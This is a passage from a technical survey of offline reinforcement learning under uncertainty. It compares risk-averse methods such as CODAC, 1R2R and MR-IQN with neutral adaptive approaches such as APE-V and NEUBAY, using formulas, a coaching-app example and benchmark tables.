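The clear gains over credible sets are in the two versions of the pest problem, which differ in the number of posterior samples. Losses there fall by 41% and 15%. In Riverswim, the difference is well within the margin of error. Maximising only the mean does slightly better than the VaR recursion in the inventory problem, and at the 30% level it also does better in Riverswim and one of the pest problems. A method designed for a percentile can therefore do worse on that percentile than one that maximises only the mean, presumably because the approximation makes the policy more cautious than a mild risk level requires.

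### Once or at every step

A static risk measure is applied once, to the policy's total return, with one model drawn from the posterior and kept throughout. A dynamic risk measure is applied at every step of the recursion, as if a new model were drawn each time. SR-MILP is static, while SRVI and the VaR recursion are dynamic.

The static version correctly describes uncertainty about an environment that is unknown but fixed. If all calls share one success rate, "always call" has a CVaR of 0.34 per call at the 5% level under both versions. With eight independent success rates and equal time in each state, the static CVaR rises to about 0.59, because errors in separate estimates partly cancel. The dynamic CVaR stays at 0.34, because it takes the worst 5% in each state before combining them, so its pessimism accumulates over the states a policy visits.

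Apart from easier computation, the main advantage of dynamic measures is time consistency, meaning that a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal later. Static CVaR lacks this property. Suppose four models are equally plausible and the level is 50%, so that CVaR averages over the worst half of the models. A good first week would leave models A and B, under which a user has ten more active days whatever the app does. A bad first week would leave C and D. Messages would then produce two active days under either model, while calls would produce five under C and none under D. At the start, the worst half is C and D, so the best plan is to use calls after a bad week, which average 2.5 days against 2 for messages. Once the bad week has happened, the worst half of the remaining models is a single model, and messages are better because calls produce no active days under D.

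Before the programme starts, C and D are the worst half of the models. Calls average 2.5 days across them and messages average 2, so the best plan is to call after a bad week. But once the bad week has happened, the worst half of the remaining models is D alone, and the same criterion favours messages. Optimising a dynamic measure involves working backwards from the later decision, so the initial plan is already to send messages after a bad week, which gives up the extra half day.

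Han and colleagues use dynamic risk measures to get this consistency. Its value depends on whether people retrain the policy. A policy trained offline and then left unchanged will follow its original plan, so the inconsistency does no harm. If the app's owners retrain it every week, they may keep abandoning plans whose early steps made sense only because of the later ones.

Static measures have an advantage in predicting a policy's return. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik prove that if a policy maximises the average return over the posterior, its true return equals the predicted return on average, even though the policy was chosen for its high predicted return. With any weight on CVaR, the true return is on average at least as high as predicted. They tested the case with no weight on CVaR (w = 0) in random problems with five states, three actions and 100 records. Planning in the model estimated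 from observed frequencies gave predictions that were consistently too high. Planning in the posterior's average model, as the dynamic version does when w = 0, reduced this bias only slightly, while the static version removed it. However, they drew the environments from the same uniform prior that they gave the algorithm, and the theorem does not apply when the prior is wrong.

### Caution that fades as data accumulate

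A Bayesian-risk MDP applies a risk measure over the posterior at every step. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far this lowers the value of a policy when the measure is CVaR. For large datasets, the average reduction at each step is approximately

γ × (posterior standard deviation of the next state's expected value) × φ(z)/β,

where φ is the standard normal density and z the normal quantile for level β. The last factor is 0.80 for the worst 50% of models, 2.06 for the worst 5% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. These reductions add up along the policy's path. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in every state and γ = 0.9, the value at the 5% level falls by about 1.9, on a scale where rewards of 1 at every step would be worth 10.

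The posterior narrows as records accumulate, so quadrupling the data halves the reduction at the same risk level. By contrast, a robust MDP with a fixed radius stays equally cautious however much data arrive, so it is better suited to a changing environment than to estimation error.

Wang and Zhou checked the formula in Frozen Lake, a game in which a player tries to cross a sixteen-square grid of slippery ice to a goal while avoiding four holes. The errors approached the predicted normal distribution, but the smallest dataset had 10,000 transitions, so the test is only weak evidence of the formula's accuracy with a few dozen records.

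Their other experiments are online. The program draws 1/β models from the posterior, plans with the CVaR of that sample, acts for ten steps, and updates the posterior. The comparison was Thompson sampling, which draws a single model and acts as if it were true. In Frozen Lake, measures over the worst 50%, 20% and 10% of models all gave lower regret than Thompson sampling. The best level depended on how hard it was to climb out of a hole:

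| Chance of escaping a hole per attempt | Best of the four levels tested |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 20% |

More caution helped when mistakes had serious consequences. But the program started without the probability of escape, so it could not have used this table to choose a level. The more cautious 1% level also took about 253 seconds of computing time, compared with 34 at the 10% level and 10 for Thompson sampling.

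In a simpler problem with ten actions and no lasting consequences, the 10% level had the lowest total regret after about 50,000 rounds and the highest after 200,000. Wang and Zhou take such results as a sign that strong caution suits offline learning, where data are limited. The early advantage fits that view, although 50,000 rounds is a lot of experience by the app's standards.

Han and colleagues found that their algorithm became less cautious over time in two small simulations, a coin-tossing game and an inventory problem. With a mild risk measure over the worst 60% of models, it converged to the best policy for the training environment within 2,000 steps, while two robust methods with fixed uncertainty sets did not. The test environment never changed, so those methods could not benefit from their extra protection.

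In offline learning, the dataset does not grow, so the reduction differs between actions but cannot fade during training. It can fade if the app's owners later retrain on a longer log, but Wang and Zhou's theorem assumes that records of the policy's own actions keep accumulating in every state. An app that sends only messages collects no new data on calls, so the CVaR of calls at the 5% level stays at 0.34.

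## Guarding against chance and ignorance with one risk measure

The risk measures in the previous section apply to expected returns, so they ignore how returns vary by chance within a model. But a patient goes through a treatment only once, and a plan that works well on average can still end badly for that patient. Some offline algorithms try to avoid both bad luck and errors caused by limited data. The earliest ones use a separate mechanism for each. A later one, 1R2R, uses a single risk measure for both, which is simpler but can fail to account for how limited the data are.

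### Separate guards: O-RAAC and CODAC

O-RAAC and CODAC both use a distributional critic, which estimates the whole distribution of an action's return rather than only its mean. The critic is usually a function Z(s, a; τ) that gives the return at quantile level τ. At τ = 0.1, the training loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, which pushes the output towards the 10th percentile. Averaging Z over all levels from 0 to 0.1 gives the CVaR at the 10% level.

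This distribution describes only aleatoric uncertainty. Four successes in five calls and 400 in 500 would give the same estimated distribution, so the algorithm needs some other protection against small samples.

O-RAAC uses imitation to protect against the critic's errors. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to produce actions like those in the dataset and a second to adjust them, by a limited amount, to raise the CVaR. They tested O-RAAC on D4RL robots with random penalties added. In one HalfCheetah dataset, every step above a speed limit had a 10% chance of a 70-point penalty. The recorded behaviour averaged 344 points overall, but only 9 in the worst tenth of runs. O-RAAC averaged 331 overall and 214 in the worst tenth. Without the imitation network, the worst tenth averaged −55, so the risk measure alone did not protect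 against the critic's errors.

Imitation works less well when the recorded behaviour is poor. The small adjustments can also lead outside the data if the imitated action is already near the edge of the dataset. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025) make this second criticism in *RAMAC*, and replace the two networks with one generative policy trained both to imitate the data and to raise the CVaR. The policy can keep several distinct ways of acting and shift probability towards the safer ones. They report better CVaR than earlier methods on D4RL tasks with random penalties, and competitive mean returns on most of these tasks.

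CODAC, by Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, adds a distributional critic to CQL. Where CQL lowers the estimated mean of actions that the policy favours more than the data do, CODAC lowers every quantile. In the idealised version that the theory covers, all quantiles of an action move down by the same amount c(s, a), so for a single decision the score is

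CVaR of the estimated returns − c(s, a).

The CVaR accounts for chance and c for lack of data, and a designer can adjust them separately.

Ma and colleagues prove that the estimated quantiles are all lower bounds on the true ones if the penalty exceeds an error bound, which shrinks as the number of records grows. For a state-action pair with five records in the eight-state coaching app, that bound is at least 7.6 times the range of possible returns. Reducing it to a tenth of the range would take about 29,000 records of the pair. The proof also assumes that returns vary smoothly over their range, so it doesn't cover returns that can only be success or failure.

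In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal past a zone that occasionally imposed a large penalty. The data came from an agent that ignored risk. CODAC learned to go around the zone, although the dataset contained no such behaviour, and its worst tenth of runs averaged −15, compared with −64 for O-RAAC and −43 for CQL. But when Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to the zone's rewards in a modified version, both CODAC and O-RAAC consistently failed to avoid the zone. Yoo and Woo attribute CODAC's failure to the smoothness assumption and to its sensitivity to settings.

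Training CODAC for CVaR rather than the mean improved its CVaR on only about half of the D4RL datasets with random penalties. Ma and colleagues suggest that the mean and the tail were correlated in these tasks, and that estimates of the tail are noisier. CODAC's own penalty mattered far more. Removing it reduced scores on three ordinary D4RL datasets from between 94 and 112 to between 6 and 26. However, penalising the whole distribution has no clear advantage when only the mean matters. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of offline learning for scheduling, replaced a penalty on the mean with CODAC's and got slightly worse schedules.

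O-RAAC and CODAC choose the action with the best CVaR from the current state onward. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, point out that this need not optimise either the static or the dynamic risk of the whole episode. The worst tenth of outcomes from a state reached by good luck may not be among the worst tenth overall. Their method optimises static risk, and they report that it outperforms earlier risk-sensitive offline algorithms.

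### How 1R2R combines them

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, start from the idea that a bad outcome is worth avoiding whether it comes from chance or from lack of data. Their algorithm, 1R2R, has no imitation term, value penalty or distributional critic. It trains an ensemble in the usual way and treats its members as equally probable. Averaging their predictions gives a single transition model,

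T̄(s′ | s, a) = average over members i of Tᵢ(s′ | s, a).

The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Start a simulation from a recorded state and choose an action with the current policy.
2. Draw several candidate next states from T̄, by picking a member at random for each candidate and sampling from its prediction.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated value and shift probability towards the worst, as far as the risk measure allows.
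4. Draw the next state from the new probabilities, store the step, and continue for a few more steps.
5. Update the policy and values with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, on a mixture of stored and real steps.

For example, with ten candidates and CVaR at the 25% level, no candidate can have more than four times its original probability of 0.1. The two worst get 0.4 each, the third worst gets 0.2, and the others get nothing. The policy therefore trains on outcomes that tend to be bad, which approximately optimises a dynamic risk measure. It is only approximate because the real steps keep their original outcomes, but Rigter and colleagues found that including real steps improved performance.

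A one-step example in the paper shows both kinds of caution at once. Ordinary training chose an action outside the data, where the ensemble wrongly predicted a high reward. Among the recorded actions, the one with the highest average reward had outcomes that varied widely. Training with CVaR at the 10% level chose a third action, which was well represented in the data and had a steadier reward.

Rigter and colleagues also give a formula for normal distributions. Suppose each member predicts a next state with standard deviation σ_A, and the members' means have standard deviation σ_E. A next state drawn from T̄ then has variance σ_A² + σ_E², the aleatoric and epistemic variances added together. If the value changes by K per unit of the next state, and μ₀ is the average prediction,

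CVaR = V(μ₀) − |K| × √(σ_A² + σ_E²) × φ(z)/β,

where φ(z)/β is the factor from the previous section, which is 0.80 for the worst half.

The two earlier predictions of how long a user will exercise both have a mean of 30 minutes. The erratic, well-documented user has σ_A = 20 and σ_E = 0.6, and the user with few records has σ_A = 5 and σ_E = 14.1. Taking the square root of the summed variances gives combined standard deviations of 20 and 15. If both distributions are normal, the worst half averages 14 minutes for the first user and 18 for the second. 1R2R would therefore rank the second prediction higher, even though it is based on fewer records.

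The measure also penalizes ignorance less when the environment is noisy. In a deterministic environment, an epistemic standard deviation of 5 minutes lowers the worst-half average by 4 minutes. If chance already contributes a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the same ignorance lowers it by only 0.5 minutes. An algorithm that relies on this one measure to prevent model exploitation is therefore less protected in noisy environments. CODAC's penalty doesn't shrink in this way, because it subtracts c regardless of the spread of outcomes.

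### The experiments of 2023

1R2R (NeurIPS 2023) was first tested on the standard D4RL robots, which are deterministic, so any spread between the ensemble's predicted next states should come from ignorance rather than chance. The aim was a high mean return, and risk aversion served only to stop the policy from exploiting model errors. 1R2R averaged 67.8 on twelve datasets, compared with 61.3 for CODAC and 31.8 for O-RAAC. Without the reweighting, training diverged on several datasets. 1R2R's scores were competitive at the time, but later methods have overtaken them, including MC-ETM, which averaged 80.8.

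Two other tasks had real randomness. In one, the program had to sell a currency before a deadline while the exchange rate moved at random. In the other, it chose doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varied from step to step. The researchers tuned every method for its average result over the worst 10% of runs.

| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, mean | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
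| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without reweighting | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In the currency task, reweighting doubled the worst-case average and lowered the mean by a fifth. A single model did nearly as well as the ensemble, so almost all of the benefit came from guarding against chance. In the HIV task, guarding against the model's errors seems to have mattered more, since RAMBO, which ignores chance, matched 1R2R within the margin of error, while CODAC, which accounts for it, did poorly. However, the HIV results varied a lot between training runs.

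The third test added random pushes to Hopper and Walker2d. Rigter and colleagues emphasise the results on data without expert behaviour, where 1R2R did best overall. Averaged over all twelve datasets, however, CQL scored 42.4 in the worst 10% of runs, ahead of 1R2R (36.9), CODAC (34.4) and RAMBO (29.1), although it has no risk measure. Its lead came from the datasets that include expert behaviour, where it scored 58.9 and 1R2R scored 36.6, so CQL would have given anyone with good demonstrations better protection against bad runs. Rigter and colleagues note that methods with a learned model tend to struggle when the data mix distinct kinds of behaviour.

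All these comparisons used settings tuned in the real simulator and scored policies by static CVaR, although 1R2R optimises a dynamic measure. Rigter and colleagues chose the dynamic measure because it discourages the policy at every step from leaving the region the data covers, and because simulating whole episodes would accumulate model errors. They concede that its risk level is hard to choose and that it can be too conservative.

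### What averaging hides

In the coaching app, disagreement between models does not make an action look riskier, although the normal-distribution formula suggests that it always would. A call ends in success or failure, so the averaged model contains only one number, the mean success rate of 0.71. A Beta(5, 2) posterior and a Beta(500, 200) posterior therefore give exactly the same averaged model, even though the second is based on a hundred times as much evidence.

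A risk measure applied to one day's outcome in the averaged model therefore can't favour messages. At the 50% level, the CVaR is 0.43 for calls and 0.19 for messages. Below about 29%, both are zero because the worst outcomes are all failures. A call even looks steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.45 against 0.49 for a message. The total variance is still the sum of the variance between models and the average variance within them, but when the mean rate is fixed, a wider spread of rates across models reduces the average variance within them by the same amount, so the total stays the same.

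This is fine for a single call. If the posterior is right, the call will succeed with probability 0.71, and a user who gets only that call has no reason to care where the 0.29 probability of failure comes from. It becomes a mistake when the same unknown rate applies repeatedly, for example when the app uses one action for a hundred days. For that example, the first row of the table gives the mean success rate, and the other rows give the average success rate in the worst 5% of cases.

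| Uncertainty included | Messages | Calls | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 0.71 | Call |
| Chance only, with the averaged rate | 0.49 | 0.62 | Call |
| Lack of data only | 0.45 | 0.34 | Message |
| Both, with one unknown rate throughout | 0.42 | 0.33 | Message |

Averaging the models first gives the second row, which understates the risk in the same way as drawing a new model at every simulation step. In the last row, a low rate causes harm every day. 1R2R is meant to guard against both kinds of uncertainty, but for outcomes like these it can't distinguish calls with five records from calls with five thousand. Applying the measure every day doesn't help, because each day's prediction still depends only on the mean rate.

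The same holds for any table of states. Averaging a Dirichlet posterior leaves one probability for each next state and discards the number of records behind those probabilities. The prior can still add some caution, as when it lowered the call rate from 0.80 to 0.71, but how much depends on the choice of prior.

Averaging the models preserves epistemic uncertainty when they disagree about where the next state will be. If one model predicts that a robot's leg will swing forward and another that it will swing back, samples from the averaged model include both outcomes, and the reweighting picks the worse one. D4RL fits this case because each next state is nearly certain if the model is right. But when the models agree on the possible outcomes and disagree about how often each occurs, averaging hides the epistemic uncertainty. Clinical and behavioural data often have this form, with outcomes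 such as whether a patient relapses or a user opens a message. Success on simulated robots is therefore weak evidence that 1R2R would be suitably cautious with a small log of human decisions.

The remedy is to calculate a value under each model before comparing the models. CVaR over the posterior of expected returns and the VaR recursion in the previous section both do this. Either can be combined with a second risk measure inside each model if chance matters too.

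### The worst of several return distributions

Yoo and Woo also keep several separate estimates, but of the return rather than the environment. Risk measures depend heavily on rare outcomes, so a small error in the estimated distribution can change the measured risk a lot. Their algorithm, MR-IQN, follows a practice from finance and minimises the model risk, the worst risk across a set of plausible return distributions.

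To build that set, MR-IQN trains several distributional critics, five in most of the experiments. For each action, it takes the lowest mean and the highest standard deviation that any critic estimates. It then measures how far each critic's distribution is from a mixture of them all, and uses the largest distance as the set's radius. The set contains every distribution with this mean and standard deviation that lies within that radius of the most pessimistic critic. A formula gives the worst distribution in the set without a search. The policy learns to make this worst case as good as possible while staying close to the recorded actions.

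At the 10% level, a normal distribution has a CVaR 1.75 standard deviations below its mean. If the radius is large enough to allow any shape, the worst CVaR is 3 standard deviations below the mean. More disagreement between the critics therefore moves the estimate from 1.75 towards 3 standard deviations below the mean. The width of each critic's distribution measures chance, and the distance between critics is a proxy for ignorance. Unlike 1R2R, the method can penalise two actions differently even if their average return distributions are the same. But the critics are trained on the same dataset, so they can all learn the same wrong distribution, just as the members of an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction.

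Yoo and Woo report in their abstract that their method reduces risk by 11.2% to 18.5% relative to the best earlier method. The most informative comparison is with a version that has the same kind of critics and imitation term but no worst-case step. In simulated currency trading, the worst half of episodes averaged 557 with that step and 454 without it, although the standard deviation across five training runs was 173. The gap was clearer under the Wang measure, which weights the whole distribution instead of only the worst part, with 1,640 against 1,308 without the step. In share trading, where uncertainty was lower, the average for the worst half hardly changed and the overall mean fell from 80 to 75. A simulated drone flying through wind reached its goal in 88% of flights, up from 82%.

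These results support the worst-case step where uncertainty is high, but they don't show that MR-IQN handles risk better than 1R2R. Yoo and Woo left 1R2R out of the main experiments because it requires advance knowledge of when an episode ends. The two methods were compared only on the standard D4RL datasets, where MR-IQN averaged 68.6 and 1R2R 67.8.

### When to treat the two differently

A single risk measure covering both chance and lack of data suits someone who faces one decision and cares only about its outcome. An organisation that wants a high average over many runs needs protection only against lack of data. In the currency task, a bank making thousands of similar sales would have lost a fifth of its proceeds by using 1R2R to avoid swings that cancel out across those sales. Rigter makes the same point in favour of robust MDPs, which are averse to epistemic uncertainty but neutral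 towards chance.

Who bears the loss also matters. Bad luck averages out for a hospital with ten thousand patients, but not for the patient who has a bad reaction. The hospital may therefore want to limit the risk to each patient, even if doing so barely changes its overall results. A wrong model, by contrast, can harm many patients at once. If one setting controlled both risks, the hospital could not choose how much weight to give one relative to the other.

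There is also a practical reason to treat chance and ignorance separately. A few hundred records can give a decent estimate of ordinary variation, but an ensemble's disagreement may greatly understate or overstate the uncertainty about the environment. With a single risk level, correcting for an overconfident ensemble also makes the policy more averse to chance. Rigter and colleagues suggest composite risk measures, which set the aversion to each source independently, as a next step for 1R2R. For the coaching app, a sensible version would ignore day-to-day luck and apply CVaR only to the unknown success rates.

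## Policies that stay neutral and adapt after deployment

The methods in the previous sections set the degree of caution before deployment and then follow a fixed rule. An app that sends only messages because its log contains just five calls will never collect the data to show whether calls work better. The fourth approach uses a policy that maximises the average return over the posterior, without a penalty for uncertainty, and bases its actions on what has happened since deployment. It can therefore try calls and go back to messages if they fail.

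### The epistemic POMDP

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the program cannot see the whole state. The epistemic POMDP is a special case in which the hidden part is the transition model. Each episode, meaning one run from start to finish, begins with a model T drawn from the posterior. T stays fixed for the episode, and the program sees only the usual states and rewards. The task is to find

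max_π E[ J(π, T) ], with T drawn from P(T | D),

where D is the dataset and π may depend on the whole history h of the episode. The real app runs in one true environment, so the random draw only represents what the program does not know. As the episode goes on, Bayes' rule updates the program's belief:

P(T | D, h) ∝ P(T | D) × P(h | T).

The posterior from the offline data thus serves as the prior at deployment.

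In a known MDP, the best action depends only on the current state. In an epistemic POMDP, it also depends on the history, because four failed calls and four successful ones are evidence for different models even if the user is now in the same state. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) prove in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that the current state and belief are enough to choose the best action.

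Suppose the coaching app runs a 30-day programme, messages are known to work 60% of the time, and the posterior for calls is Beta(5, 2). A simple adaptive policy calls on the first five days. If at least three calls succeed, the posterior mean for calls is 0.67 or more and the policy keeps calling. Otherwise the mean is 0.58 or less and the policy sends messages for the remaining 25 days. The table gives the expected number of successes in 30 days.

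| True success rate of calls | Always message | Always call | Five-day trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 0.9 | 18.0 | 27.0 | 26.9 |
| Average over Beta(5, 2) | 18.0 | 21.4 | 21.7 |

The trial yields 2.7 fewer successes than messages if calls are poor and 8.9 more if they are excellent. It does only slightly better than "always call" on average, but much better in the bad models. The CVaR at the 5% level rises from 0.34 successes a day to about 0.51. The ability to revert therefore gives some of the protection against bad outcomes that a risk measure would, although the objective is risk-neutral.

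Trying an action can be worthwhile even when it looks worse. If only three of the five recorded calls had succeeded, the posterior would be Beta(4, 3), with mean 0.57, and a fixed neutral policy would send messages. Trying calls for five days, and continuing them only after four or five successes, would still average 18.7 successes, against 18.0 for messages. The trial days would average slightly fewer successes than messages, but their results would improve the choice of action for the remaining 25 days.

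### The argument for memory, and APE-V

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy without memory can perform far worse than the best adaptive one. They illustrate this with a room that has four doors, one of them unlocked. An image shows which door is unlocked, so the environment is formally fully observable, but a program trained on few images may misread a new one. A memoryless policy that picks the most likely door will then pull the same locked door until the episode ends, because the state does not change. Pessimism may change which door the policy picks, but the policy will still try only that door.

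If the program gives the four doors probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the memoryless policy gets out 40% of the time. A policy that tries the next most likely door after each failure always gets out, after two attempts on average. Choosing a door at random every time also works eventually, but takes four attempts on average. Ghosh and colleagues see this as an after-the-fact justification for the randomised policies common in offline learning.

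Their algorithm, APE-V, avoids learning a posterior over transition models, which they consider too hard to do accurately in most applications. It trains an ensemble of value functions instead, each standing for one plausible environment. The members start an episode with equal weights b_k, and after each real step the algorithm updates these weights:

new b_k ∝ b_k × exp( −[ Q_k(now) − (r + γQ_k(next)) ]² ).

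A member loses weight when the reward and the next state's value differ from what it predicted. The policy receives the state and the weights, and maximises the weighted average of the values. Training pairs recorded transitions with randomly chosen weights, so the policy learns how to act under many different beliefs. The training targets also use the updated weights, so the values can reflect what the policy would learn from a step.

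The squared error is only a substitute for a likelihood. Suppose one member expects calls to succeed 90% of the time, another expects 30%, and a call fails. In a one-day version of the app, APE-V's rule gives the second member 67% of the weight, while Bayes' rule would give it 87.5%. If a success were worth 10 points instead of 1, the same failure would give the second member practically all the weight, even though a correct belief would not depend on the units of the reward.

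APE-V had the highest success rate in a version of the door problem that used real photographs. It could often get out even when only one ensemble member classified the image correctly, whereas averaging the members worked badly once most of them were wrong. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a conservative version and 24% for a version without an ensemble. With 1,000 training mazes, it solved 79% and both alternatives solved 75%, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs.

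The gains on D4RL were smaller. On one Walker2d dataset, APE-V scored 82.9, compared with 78.7 for SAC-N, the pessimistic method it builds on. On a Hopper dataset, it scored lower than SAC-N, 98.5 against 101.8. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement relatively minor and suggest that these datasets rarely leave several clearly different hypotheses open. In a further Walker2d test, APE-V did better than any policy that followed one member throughout, so switching between members helped. But the D4RL version trained its members with SAC-N, so these results provide little evidence about a neutral objective.

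### From MAPLE to NEUBAY

MAPLE (2021) trains a recurrent policy, a neural network whose internal memory summarises the history, using simulations from an ensemble of transition models. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, MAPLE simulates at most 20 steps, stops if the state leaves preset bounds, and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. It is therefore adaptive but not neutral. It also starts new simulations from memory contents saved from earlier versions of the policy, although the current version would have summarised the same history differently.

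NEUBAY, whose name comes from "neutral Bayesian", drops the penalty and stores full histories. It works as follows:

1. Train 100 transition models on the dataset.
2. Pick a random point in a recorded trajectory and feed the recurrent policy the real history up to that point.
3. Draw one model and let the policy act in it. Stop when the episode ends, or when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.
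4. Update the policy and its values on a mixture of real and simulated trajectories, then return to step 2.

The policy can learn to adapt because each rollout, or simulated trajectory, uses one model throughout. If the app drew a new call rate every day, five failed calls would carry no information about the sixth, so the policy would gain nothing by remembering them.

The paper demonstrates this with the two-option problem described earlier, in which the dataset contains only one option and that option succeeds half the time. During a 100-step episode, the neutral policy tries the other option and then settles on whichever seems better. It loses a little when the other option is worse and gains a lot when it is better. A heavily penalised policy always stays with the option in the dataset.

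Ghosh and colleagues expect adaptation to help less when the data contain no examples of an alternative. In their example of driving through a city, trying an unfamiliar side street can help because a few recorded trips used one. Without such trips in the data, they expect no improvement over staying on the main roads. The two works make different assumptions about the probabilities a program assigns before it has any data. In the two-option problem, the ensemble's random starting weights happened to produce models in which the unseen option was better, so trying it was worthwhile.

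### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

Without a penalty, the training algorithm needs some other protection against values that are too high. NEUBAY relies mainly on long rollouts. After H simulated steps, the estimated value of the starting action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r_H + γ^H × Q(end of rollout).

The last term is the weak point because the policy favours actions whose values are overestimated. If rollouts are short, updates may also never start from the states where rollouts end, so the values of those states are never corrected. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 50 at the end of a rollout adds 47.5 to the starting value if the rollout lasts five steps, 26 if it lasts 64 and 0.3 if it lasts 512.

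Longer rollouts replace this term with simulated rewards, which also contain errors. The paper's bound on the remaining error compares the estimate with the policy's value in the learned model, so it doesn't include error from differences between the model and the real environment. This is why NEUBAY stops a rollout when disagreement becomes too large.

The experiments strongly support long rollouts for this algorithm. With the cut-off at the largest disagreement in the dataset, a quarter of rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps in most tasks with 1,000-step episodes. The average score on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets was 80.1 with this cut-off, but fell to 45.1 with the cut-off at the 99th percentile of disagreement and 22.5 at the 90th. Where scores collapsed, estimated values were far above the returns the policies achieved.

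Long rollouts can also help a penalised method. ADM-v2, another 2026 algorithm, simulates whole episodes and performs well with an uncertainty penalty. In its own tests, very long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when it was weak.

NEUBAY's disagreement cut-off also distinguishes it from the two-option demonstration, whose simulation had no such cut-off even though the ensemble disagreed far more on the unseen option. NEUBAY would stop the simulation immediately after choosing that option and rely on the estimated value of what follows. It can learn to adapt where its models agree fairly well, but it gets little simulated practice at trying something very unfamiliar and then switching back.

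### NEUBAY on the benchmarks

The researchers tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. D4RL and NeoRL both include locomotion tasks with HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, but NeoRL's data cover a narrower range of behaviour. In Adroit, a robot manipulates objects, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison below is with the best method that uses a transition model.

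| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY is close to the best conservative method on D4RL locomotion and well behind on the other three. It achieved the highest mean score so far on seven individual datasets, but only three of these gains were statistically significant. On the medium-quality Walker2d data, for example, it averaged 106.4 against a previous best of 95.5, with a standard deviation of 23 across six training runs. (The researchers tuned two settings per dataset in the real simulator.)

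*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* also groups the datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. It did better with moderate coverage than on low-quality data, although the two-option problem suggests that its advantage should be clearest on low-quality data, where good actions are missing. A plausible reason is that a policy can adapt only if its models are accurate enough to show what the outcomes of its trials mean.

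Narrow coverage was the main weakness. The paper attributes the poor results in AntMaze to hard-to-model contacts between the robot and its surroundings, and to rewards so rare that exploration seldom finds them.

### Penalties, ensemble size and memory

The researchers then changed one part of NEUBAY at a time. The Adroit and AntMaze columns cover only the tasks with non-zero scores, so NEUBAY's averages are higher here.

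| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Small penalty (λ = 0.04) | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| Large penalty (λ = 5) | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| 20 models | 71.6 | 60.3 | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| 5 models | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

On average, a penalty helped little anywhere, and a large one did considerable harm. But the effect varied widely between datasets. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on the medium-quality Hopper data and from 24.5 to 48.2 on the random Hopper data. Each dataset that benefited needed a different λ. The comparison somewhat favours NEUBAY, because the penalised versions kept the other settings that worked best without a penalty.

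A large ensemble mattered in all four benchmarks. Each rollout uses one model, so the size of the ensemble determines how many different environments the policy trains in. With only five models, the policy can learn the peculiarities of each, and the real environment may resemble none of them.

Removing memory from NEUBAY lowered its score by 4 points on D4RL locomotion, raised it by 2 on NeoRL, and reduced it from 43.2 to 1.3 on AntMaze. Remembering failed routes may be particularly useful in a maze, but memory seems to explain little of NEUBAY's performance on the running and hopping robots, where rollout length made a much larger difference.

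The overall benchmark scores are weaker evidence for adaptation than they might seem. The benchmarks test policies in the same simulators that produced the data, and they don't measure whether a policy improves during an episode, so a neutral policy can score well without learning anything after deployment.

### Posterior sampling without adaptation

Some recent methods keep a posterior over transition models but train policies that have no memory. PSPO, the posterior-sampling algorithm of Lin and colleagues, simulates experience with models drawn from an ensemble and does not subtract an uncertainty penalty. Its policy depends only on the current state. Its main objective also draws a new model at every step, which amounts to planning in the averaged model, so the policy gains nothing from finding out which model is right. Drawing one model per episode instead would give the objective of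 the epistemic POMDP, but the policy would still need memory to adapt.

PSPO's posterior is also unusual. It gives each model a weight proportional to

prior weight × exp(−β × F),

where F is the average squared difference between the current value estimates and the values that follow from the model's predictions. If F is 1 for one model and 2 for another, with equal priors and β = 1, the first gets 73% of the weight. A model therefore gains weight by agreeing with the value estimates. If these are wrong, the weighting can favour models that share the mistake. Lin and colleagues prove that repeated updates of the weights, values and policy settle down under certain conditions, but settling on mutually consistent estimates does not make them correct.

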